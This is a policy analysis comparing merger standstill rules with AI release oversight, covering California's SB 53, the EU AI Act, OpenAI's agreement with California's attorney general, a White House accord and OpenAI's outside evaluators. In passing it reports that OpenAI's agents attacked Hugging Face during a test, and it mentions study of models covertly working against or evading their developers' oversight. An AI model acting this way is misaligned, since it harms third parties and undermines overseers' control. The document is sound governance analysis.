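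US and EU merger review both change the default when the deadline passes. Until then the merger cannot go ahead, and afterwards it can if the authority has not acted. The company therefore cannot gain by acting before the authority has finished, and the authority cannot block a merger by never deciding. To stop a merger, the US authorities must also persuade a court, whereas the European Commission can prohibit one itself.

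The fines do not depend on whether the merger was harmful. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million, which courts later reduced slightly, for interfering in PT Portugal's business before it had permission to buy the company, even though the Commission later approved the purchase. In January 2025, three American oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, a US record for this type of violation, because the buyers had taken over some of the target's decisions during the waiting period and stopped it from drilling new wells.

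A fine has to exceed what a company gains by ignoring the rule. In 2023 the European Commission fined Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, €432 million for completing its purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests, before the Commission had finished reviewing the deal. According to the Commission, Illumina had weighed the likely fine against the fee it would owe if the deal fell through. The following year the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission never had jurisdiction over the deal, and the fine lapsed. Unclear rules about which deals a standstill covers can therefore undo even a large fine.

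A standstill would fit the release of an AI model fairly well. If the company has to wait, a reviewer does not have to accept more risk just because customers already depend on the model. The case for a standstill is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

The penalty would need to be closer to the European one, because if a company earns $10 million a day from a new model, a fine of $53,088 a day takes only about half of 1 per cent of that. A standstill need not delay every release for long. In recent years the American authorities have asked for more information in only about 2 per cent of notified mergers, and the rest have gone through after the first waiting period or sooner. A rule for models could give reviewers 20 business days after they receive a complete file, with one extension for the few models that worry them.

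Companies usually close a merger on a single day, but they release a model gradually, to staff, then to partners, then to the public. The rule would have to specify which step needs permission, just as the Commission had to decide how much influence Altice could have over PT Portugal before the purchase. Two companies waiting to merge also do the public little harm, whereas a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which a standstill before public release would not have prevented.

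### What the laws on AI say about timing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to comply.

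| Rule | Before release | What the company must report, and how fast | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report on the model by the day of release | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury; risks from internal use every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
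| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish similar information | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Nobody under this law; fines reach $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and its code | Tell the Commission within two weeks that a model meets the computing threshold; under the code, send the AI Office a report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Under the code, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the company need not wait for permission |
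| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | The company may give the government access for up to 30 days | No fixed duty | Nobody under this order |

The American laws and the European code deal mainly with late disclosure. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, which would probably violate SB 53 today. But none of these rules requires a waiting period between disclosure and launch, so a company can comply by publishing its report an hour before launch, which leaves outsiders no time to respond.

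The definition of an incident also determines which events companies must report. OpenAI waited 29 days after its security team recorded the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government. SB 53 sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents, but as we read the law, these mainly involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater danger of catastrophe. A break-in in which no patient records were stolen might not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have to notify California's emergency services office rather than the owner of the website.

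The deadline for disclosing changes to a company's safety framework is also loose. SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so a weaker rule can apply for a month before outsiders learn of it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about this. Internal use of models gets less attention than release. OpenAI applies the framework it wrote for Californian and European law to its released models, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from the model getting around oversight.

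The American executive order comes closest to a standstill period. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, not the developer, decides which models it covers. Developers may then give the government access "up to 30 days" before they release a model to "other trusted partners". This is a maximum, so two days would also satisfy the order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full 30 days. If many developers allow for the full period, it could become customary even though it is voluntary.

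### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI accepted firmer limits in October 2025, when it needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to object to its restructuring. The attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release and "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.

Under these two powers, if the committee does not act, a release that needs its approval is normally blocked, while one it can only halt normally goes ahead. The memorandum leaves the details to a contract between the nonprofit and the business. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by a coalition critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", and asks the company to disclose the contract's wording.

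Under the memorandum, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control of the business or of its mission. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, and one that lacks any required information does not count as filed, so OpenAI would gain nothing by sending a notice after hours or leaving out information. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

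But the 21 days do not apply to model releases, and the attorney general gets time to object but not a veto. For a material change to the safety committee's authority, the memorandum requires "advance notice" but does not specify a number of days. The memorandum does give the attorney general's office some influence over what OpenAI discusses with the office. Senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, and the two sides set the agenda together.

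The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than the wording of any agreement, although he did not say which models were delayed or for how long.

The committee may be limited more by a lack of information than by a lack of authority. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff to oversee the business. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They patched a server that the agents had crashed and resumed the tests on 7 July. The committee may well have had the authority to intervene,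 since its remit includes model development, but the public does not know whether anyone told it.

OpenAI also had a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners call this the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors, all except Kolter and Christiano, sit on both boards. They also suspect a public relations move. A director's motives for joining matter less than whether he receives the information he needs.

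Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A court can impose changes that OpenAI never agreed to, but the suit came four months after the attack.

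### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

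The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, under which the committee will "receive reports" from the internal teams and the outside evaluators. This could be an improvement, because directors who hear from evaluators directly depend less on what the chief executive tells them. OpenAI's directors had difficulty with that dependence in 2022 and 2023.

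The four commitments set no dates, however, and none requires a release to wait for an audit. A company could launch a model in January, receive the auditor's report in June and still comply. The companies also keep control of much of the content. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. The signatories acknowledged that the measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

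### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and those organisations, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
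| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

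An employee can usually talk to any colleague and read their team's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, adds that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

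OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and request formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Some limits are reasonable, since a leak of training methods or weights could itself do harm.

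Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He has a grievance, but he was also the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such access works. On the published terms, we think he is right that the access is not employee-like. It is still more than those evaluators had. They were on site for two days at first and six in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

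Negotiating scope is a form of agenda control. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI had to agree to the choice of run and the access METR would get. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also cannot delay a release, although Transluce's planned second assessment would cover how test results affect release decisions.

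Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and its reports will list the questions it could not assess. Readers will therefore learn something about what OpenAI kept off the agenda, even without the answers.

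### Stalling, authorship and withdrawal

People can use nearly all these safeguards to stall. A reviewer can pause the deadline by asking for one more document, and a member can demand fresh notice after a trivial edit. Merger investigations sometimes outlast the companies' patience or financing, so a lawful deal can fail without any ruling against it. Rules can limit each power to delay by allowing only one request for documents, setting a final date, and stating in advance what happens if no decision is made by then. These limits also weaken the safeguards, because some dangers will be discovered only after the final date.

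Whoever writes the safeguards also holds agenda power. OpenAI helped write the terms for the people who assess it, and the companies that signed the accord will help set the standards they themselves must meet. Somebody has to write the rules, so this problem never disappears, but it is smaller when the writers do not yet know which model or result the rules will affect, and when someone outside the company has to agree. California could obtain precise notice rules because OpenAI needed something from the attorney general, whereas an evaluator that needs OpenAI's permission for access is in a much weaker position.

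A company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard or quietly reduce it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause and as OpenAI appears to have done with employee-like access. The memorandum is harder to escape because ending it requires both parties' written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. A voluntary promise still has some force if it is specific and public. Critics could compare Altman's words with the November terms within a day, which would have been impossible if he had promised only to work closely with experts. Companies could give their promises more force by agreeing in advance that evaluators may disclose any later cut in their access and what they were examining at the time.
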